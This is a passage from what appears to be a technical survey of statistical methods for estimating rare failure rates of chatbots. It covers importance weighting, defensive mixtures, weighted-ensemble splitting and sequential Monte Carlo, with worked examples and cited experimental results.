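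Some of this difficulty disappears if the analyst fits a model of the environment and queries the target policy on new histories that the model generates. Zhang and Jiang prove polynomial guarantees for this approach if the logged policy has no memory, or if each single observation carries enough information about the hidden state. They leave open the case where the logged policy has memory and the state can be inferred only from a series of observations, which they conjecture is intractable. For a chatbot, the approach means building a user simulator from the logs and letting the new model talk to it. This is feasible because a language model can be run on any text. But the guarantees assume that the true environment is among the candidate models, which is a strong assumption for a simulator of human users.

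A short window can fail badly when users differ permanently. In the earlier case, 20% of real users and 50% of simulated ones are pushy throughout. If pushy users provoke a failure in 5% of late turns and others never do, the true rate is 1%. After forty turns the ratios are all close to 1, so a window of recent turns corrects almost nothing and the estimate stays near 2.5%. Truncation has removed the early ratios, which contain the correction. The full weight would have been safe to use, since it stays between 0.4 and 1.6 here and causes no variance problem.

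Persistent memory can have the same effect when the full weight is unusable. Suppose that in the running example the model fails at turn 50 exactly when the user pressed in all of the first three turns. The true rate is 0.8%, but every window that begins after turn 3 gives 12.5% on average. If instead the logged users press 20% of the time and the target users press half the time, truncated weighting gives 0.8% when the true rate is 12.5%. This underestimate is more dangerous than the overestimate, and it is likely whenever the logged users are gentler than the users of interest.

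### Comparing estimates across windows

An analyst who reports a truncated estimate should also report how it changes with $k$. The comparison has to use the same turns for every window, because longer windows would otherwise exclude more of the early turns, and the estimate may then change merely because failures are more common late in a conversation. The analyst calculates the estimate, its standard error and the effective sample size of the failures for each $k$, increasing $k$ until a few weights dominate. The comparison should also include full weights if their effective sample size is adequate, as it would be with permanently pushy users.

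In the example with a memory, the estimates would average 2.23%, 1.55% and 1.25% at $k$ = 0, 4 and 8. The steady fall indicates that the simulator's early pressing still inflates the result. The second drop is 0.45 times the first, which matches the factor of $e^{-4/5}$ for a mixing time of 5 turns. If later drops shrank by the same factor, the estimate would reach the true rate of 1.0%. Real estimates are noisier, and this extrapolation assumes that the effect of old turns fades at a constant rate. Reporting the direction in which the estimate was moving, along with its value at the chosen $k$, is still informative.

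A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks. When only the first three turns matter, the average estimate is 12.5% for every $k$ up to 46, so Lepski's method would accept a short window even though it omits those turns. The weights collapse long before $k$ reaches 46.

The analyst can check for such effects without long products of ratios by taking sampled conversations with similar recent turns, or the same summary, and comparing failure rates between those that began differently. In this case, conversations that opened with three pressing turns would always fail at turn 50 and the others never would, so a hundred conversations would make the difference obvious. The comparison needs a fair number of failures, which a simulator that makes failures common can supply.

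If the model is available, the evaluator can also run an experiment on conversations that ended in failure, replacing the opening of each with one from another conversation, keeping the last $k$ turns word for word, and having the model generate its final reply many times. If the failure rate changes, the model's reply depends on text outside the window, and the ratios for those turns have to stay in the weight. If it doesn't change, the early turns may still affect what users write later, which the experiment holds fixed. The comparison of similar conversations doesn't detect that influence either, so the evaluator should also check whether different openings lead to different turns after the window begins.

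## Choosing a sampler whose weights stay bounded in long conversations

Truncated weights and summaries help with conversations already collected, but they usually add some bias. An evaluator who still controls the sampler can limit the weights before drawing any conversations and keep the estimate unbiased.

### Changing only a few turns

Only the turns at which $q$ differs from $p$ add to the variance, so the evaluator can keep the second moment at $M^k$ by changing just $k$ of the $T$ turns. This is easiest when only the model differs, because the target model can write all the other replies.

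Angell and colleagues do this within a single reply. Their unsafe model writes the first few tokens and the target model writes the rest, so the weight includes only the ratios for those first tokens. They choose the switching point and steering strength by comparing settings on a tenth of their harmful requests, then use one setting for all of them. In a chat, the unsafe model could write the first two or three replies before the target takes over. This suits failures that early steering can trigger, such as a model that keeps helping with a harmful task once it has started.

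Switching back early makes the weights less variable but can make a failure estimate worse. Suppose the model fails only if the user presses in every turn of a ten-turn conversation, which real users do about once in ten million conversations. The table shows what happens if the simulator presses half the time in some turns and 20% of the time in the rest.

| Turns with extra pressing | Failures per million simulated conversations | Conversations for 10% error |
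|---|---|---|
| 0 (direct sampling) | 0.1 | 977 million |
| 3 | 1.6 | 62 million |
| 10 | 977 | 102,000 |

Each additional changed turn cuts the required sample size by a factor of about 2.5 for this failure, but raises it by 36% for a failure unrelated to pressure. The evaluator therefore needs a rough idea of how long the pressure has to last before deciding how many turns to change.

### Mixing in the target

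Another way to limit the weights is to draw part of the sample from the target $p$, which statisticians call defensive importance sampling. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the share drawn from $p$. *Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient* (2026) notes that $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary importance sampling and $\alpha = 1$ gives direct sampling. It matters a great deal whether the mixing happens at every turn or once per conversation.

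Angell and colleagues mix the target and the unsafe model at every token, so the sampler's probability for the next token is $\alpha$ times the target's probability plus $1-\alpha$ times the unsafe model's. The ratio of the target's probability to the sampler's is then at most $1/\alpha$ for each token, but the product of these ratios over $T$ tokens can be as large as $1/\alpha^T$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the guaranteed limit for a 500-token reply is $10^{500}$, which is too large to be useful. Mixing at every turn of a conversation has the same problem, because the limit grows exponentially with the number of turns.

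To mix once per conversation, the evaluator flips a biased coin before the first message. With probability $\alpha$ the whole conversation comes from $p$, and otherwise it all comes from $q$. The weight is

$$W_{\text{mix}} = \frac{p(\tau)}{\alpha\,p(\tau) + (1-\alpha)\,q(\tau)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The limit holds at any length because the denominator always contains $\alpha\,p(\tau)$. The formula is the same whichever distribution produced the conversation, so the evaluator has to score every conversation under both. *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (2024) defines its mixture over whole trajectories. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, mix over whole inputs to estimate how often language models fail at school mathematics problems. Their sampler learns which numbers in a problem cause errors, and in the best case it needed 156 times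 fewer model calls than uniform sampling.

In the running example with $\alpha = 0.1$, turn-level mixing makes the simulator press 47% of the time instead of 50%, which lowers $M$ only from 1.36 to 1.29. The table gives the second moments of the weights.

| Turns | No mixing | Mixing at every turn | Mixing by conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 22 | 13 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 469 | 170 | 7.1 |
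| 50 | 4.75 million | 375,000 | 9.5 |

Although the second moment in the last column is bounded, at fifty turns the method amounts to direct sampling from $p$ with $\alpha n$ draws. A typical conversation from the simulator has a weight of about 0.000016, while 89% of the conversations from $p$ have weights above 9.6, so almost all of the estimate comes from the conversations drawn from $p$. For a failure that occurs in 1% of conversations and is unrelated to pressing, 10,000 mixed conversations give a relative error of 31%, about the same as 1,000 direct ones, whereas 10,000 direct conversations would give 10%.

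Mixing mainly protects against a bad sampler. With $\alpha = 0.1$, even a bad sampler gives an estimate about as precise as direct sampling with a tenth as many conversations. A good sampler loses little, because the weight is at most $W_T/(1-\alpha)$ as well as at most $1/\alpha$. For the failure that requires pressing in all five turns, the sample needed for a 10% error rises from about 3,100 conversations to 3,450. *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) points out that a large $\alpha$ wastes a good sampler, because the estimate then approaches direct sampling and its large variance.

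Two changes improve the method with almost no extra effort. The evaluator can draw a fixed number of samples from each component, which is at least as good as choosing a component at random for each sample, according to *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014). The evaluator can also compute the weight only up to the first failure, by using the probabilities of the history up to that turn in the formula for $W_{\text{mix}}$.

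### Spreading the pressure over many possible turns

A mixture can have more than two components, which helps with failures that need sustained pressure at an unknown time. Suppose the model fails if the user presses ten times in a row anywhere in a fifty-turn conversation. The sampler can pick one of the 41 possible starting turns at random, press half the time for the next ten turns, and imitate real users everywhere else. If $W^{(s)}$ is the weight the conversation would have if $s$ were the only possible starting turn, the correct weight is

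$$W = \left(\frac{1}{41}\sum_{s=1}^{41}\frac{1}{W^{(s)}}\right)^{-1}.$$

This is the harmonic mean of the 41 weights, which never exceeds their ordinary mean. The second moment is therefore at most $1.36^{10} \approx 22$, compared with 4.75 million when the simulator presses half the time throughout. A conversation containing ten pressing turns in a row has a weight of at most $41 \times 0.4^{10} \approx 0.0043$, so this sampler needs at least 230 times fewer conversations than direct sampling. The calculation takes little compute, because the per-turn probabilities under $p$ and the pressing simulator determine all 41 weights.

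Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid the product of ratios altogether. Each component of their mixture multiplies the model's probability for a whole text by a factor that depends on a score, such as how hard the text is to read. The model's probabilities cancel, so the weight depends only on the score. Such a component can't generate text one token at a time, so Dorman and colleagues cut an existing text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result. They also have to estimate a normalising constant for each component. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵, it found none. They attribute this to the small edits, which rarely lead from one kind of text to a very different kind.

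### Splitting promising conversations

Likelihood ratios disappear entirely if every message comes from $p$. The difficulty is then the old one that failures are rare, and splitting addresses it by copying partial conversations that seem likely to fail. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a version that physicists developed for simulating proteins. It keeps a fixed number $N$ of partial texts, each with a weight, and the weights always add up to 1. Their texts are single replies, but the steps carry over to conversations:

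1. Start $N$ conversations, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Continue every conversation to the next checkpoint by sampling from $p$. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the conversations into bins according to some signal of how close they are to failing.
4. Give each occupied bin roughly the same number of places. Fill a bin's places by drawing from its conversations with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and share the bin's total weight equally among the copies.
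5. Repeat from step 2 until the conversations end, then add up the weights of those that failed.

To estimate the rate of the failure that requires pressing in all ten turns, we can run 1,000 conversations with two bins, one for users who have pressed every time so far and one for everybody else. About 200 users press in the first turn, and resampling turns them into 500 conversations with a total weight of 0.2. About 100 of these users press again, and resampling turns them into 500 with a total weight of 0.04. After ten turns, about 100 conversations have failed, each with a weight of about 10⁻⁹. These weights add up to a value close to the true rate of 1.02 × 10⁻⁷, with a relative standard error of about 28%. Direct sampling would need 124 million conversations to reach the same error.

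The error also grows slowly with conversation length. The probability of pressing in all fifty turns is about 10⁻³⁵, and the same 1,000 conversations estimate it with an error of about 70%. The number of conversations needed for a fixed error is roughly proportional to the number of turns. This is the best possible case, because the bins separate the conversations that can still fail from those that can't.

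### Why splitting is unbiased

Let $\psi(h)$ be the probability, under $p$, that a conversation with history $h$ ends in failure. At any checkpoint, the weighted total

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\psi(h_i)$$

is the failure probability that the current set of conversations represents. At the start every history is empty, so $S$ equals the true failure rate. At the end $\psi$ is 1 for failures and 0 for the rest, so $S$ equals the estimate.

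Neither step in between changes $S$ on average. Continuing a conversation under $p$ may raise or lower its chance of failing, but the average of the new chances is the old one. In the resampling step, suppose bin $b$ has total weight $W_b$ and $n_b$ places. Each copy has weight $W_b/n_b$ and comes from conversation $i$ with probability $w_i/W_b$, so the bin's expected contribution afterwards is

$$n_b \cdot \frac{W_b}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b}\frac{w_i}{W_b}\,\psi(h_i) = \sum_{i \in b} w_i\,\psi(h_i),$$

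which is what it was before. The argument works for any bins, even ones the evaluator chooses after looking at the conversations so far, provided that every occupied bin keeps at least one place.

The bins affect the variance because resampling adds $\sum_b W_b^2 V_b/n_b$, where $V_b$ is the variance of $\psi$ among the conversations in bin $b$. A useful signal therefore puts conversations with similar chances of failing into the same bin, but it doesn't have to estimate those chances correctly. Resampling on a signal unrelated to failure makes the estimate less precise than direct sampling would. If the failure in the last example had nothing to do with pressing, half of the conversations would end up with almost no weight, and a sample of 1,000 would be about as informative as 500 direct conversations.

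### What the experiments found

A harmfulness score reveals little about a text that has barely begun, so Liu, Didier and colleagues first grouped partial texts by the model's internal activations and switched to the score later. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories wrote 20-token continuations. They resampled every four tokens, used 14,336 partial stories per run, and repeated the run 40 times. The table shows the results for a prompt whose probability of a toxic continuation was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, as estimated from about a million direct samples.

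| Signal for the bins | Mean estimate | Standard deviation across runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, then score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |

The last column is the number of direct samples that one weighted-ensemble sample replaces. With the better signal, this is about two, a modest gain. The close match between the first mean and the reference is partly luck, since the reference is based on about 13 toxic stories and the mean of 40 runs has a standard error of about 25%. The clearest benefit is that nearly every run found some toxic stories, whereas about 84% of direct-sampling runs of the same size would find none.

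The method of Angell and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ across runs, while direct sampling on the same total budget would have had about 2.9 × 10⁻⁵. Most of that budget, 10,240 samples, went into constructing the sampler, so importance sampling would compare better if the evaluator could reuse one sampler for many estimates.

These runs also show that the effective sample size of the failures is misleading after splitting. It averaged 752 with the better signal, which would normally imply a relative error of about 4%, but the estimates varied by 155% of their mean from run to run. Many of the failing texts shared the same few beginnings, yet the formula counts them as independent. The safe way to get an error bar is to repeat the whole procedure several times and compare the results.

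A second test sent harmful requests to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, with 256-token replies and 1,024 partial replies per run. Averaged over five runs, the two-signal version came within 6.5% to 35% of the reference rates, closer than the other methods in every category. But some of these failures were common enough that direct sampling would have been about as precise. For a disinformation request with a failure rate of 2.6%, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, and direct sampling with 1,024 replies would have had 0.50.

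Splitting has an advantage when the definition of failure changes. Because every text comes from $p$, the evaluator can judge the finished texts again under the new definition and still get an unbiased estimate. When Liu, Didier and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold for another prompt, the true rate rose to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. Splitting's stored samples gave an estimate of 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ with the better signal, while samples from the two methods that had learned a sampler for the old threshold gave less than half the true rate.

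### Resetting the weights and sharing the past

This algorithm belongs to the sequential Monte Carlo family. Basic sequential Monte Carlo samples the conversations from $q$. After each turn, the evaluator multiplies each weight by $\rho_t$, draws a new set of conversations in proportion to the weights, and resets all the weights to be equal. The final estimate stays unbiased because it includes the product of the average weights before each reset. With 1,000 fifty-turn conversations in the running example, this method reduces the standard error of the mean weight from 69 to 0.13.

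Resampling moves the remaining degeneracy from the weights into the histories. Each round drops some conversations and copies others, so the survivors come to share their early turns. If the evaluator resamples after every turn, the 1,000 conversations at turn fifty descend from only about 30 different openings. This hardly matters for a failure that depends on the last few turns. But if a failure depends on the user pressing in each of the first three turns, which 0.8% of real users do, roughly four runs in five would give an estimate of zero. Resampling only when the effective sample size gets low reduces the problem. So does a separate bin for conversations where the user pressed in all three turns, because resampling always keeps some conversations from each occupied bin.

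Plain resampling favours conversations that are typical of $p$, not ones that are about to fail. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) addresses outcomes that can only be determined from the finished text. It adds a "twist", a learned function that favours partial texts likely to lead to the outcome. *Foresight* (2026) uses a classifier as the twist and points out that the estimate stays unbiased for any positive twist, even an inaccurate one. Taking the probability directly from the same classifier would give a biased estimate with no error bar.

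### What a many-turn version needs

No one in this literature has split whole conversations turn by turn to estimate a rare failure. Such a study would first need a signal of progress towards failure. Some failures come in degrees, such as the excessively long and repetitive replies studied in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026). For these, each step can require a longer or more repetitive reply than the last. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues work with single prompts and need only the model's output.

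A yes-or-no failure, such as an agent deleting important data, has no such scale. Yang and colleagues argue that learning one from examples is a rare-event problem too, since a failure with probability $\mu$ appears only once in about $1/\mu$ ordinary samples. The ideal signal is the probability of eventual failure, and its value before the first token is the number the evaluator wants. This is a serious objection to learning an accurate signal from ordinary samples, but a weaker objection to using a rough one, because splitting needs only an approximate ordering and a poor signal makes the estimate less precise without making it invalid.

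The internal states of a judge model are one candidate. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 2,016 conversations of 20 turns in which one language model tried to get another to break its rules, and scored each reply from the activations of a third model that judges safety. Their estimates of the failure rate at individual turns were within 2.6% of the observed rates on average, although the observed rates were uncertain by about 28%. But the attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, and the rare rates came from multiplying by an assumed share of attackers among all users, such as one in a thousand. The study therefore shows that a harmful reply can be detected from the activations, but not that a failure at turn 15 can be predicted from them at turn 5.

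The second requirement is a user simulator that the evaluator can stop and resume. Whenever a run reaches a new level, *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026), which simulates failures in communication networks, stores everything the simulator needs to resume from that point. For a chat, this includes the transcript, both system prompts, the simulated user's persona and hidden mood, and any notes the model keeps. For an agent, it also includes files, databases and the state of every tool. Copies resumed from the same saved state each need fresh random numbers, or they will all continue identically.

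A restartable simulator also lets us renew the shared openings. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which discards the samples below a threshold, copies the rest, and alters the copies with random moves that preserve the right distribution. For conversations of fixed length, such a move could cut a copy at a random turn, regrow it under $p$, and keep the new version only if it still passes the threshold. Early cuts would bring in new openings, but the earlier the cut, the less likely the new version is to pass.

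Conversations with real people can't be restarted partway through, so splitting alone estimates the failure rate among simulated users. To estimate the rate among real users, the evaluator can multiply each conversation's weight by the user ratio at every turn before sorting it into a bin. The estimate is unbiased if the ratios are correct, and resampling keeps a few conversations from holding most of the weight. But errors in the estimated ratios still multiply from turn to turn, and more splitting doesn't correct them.
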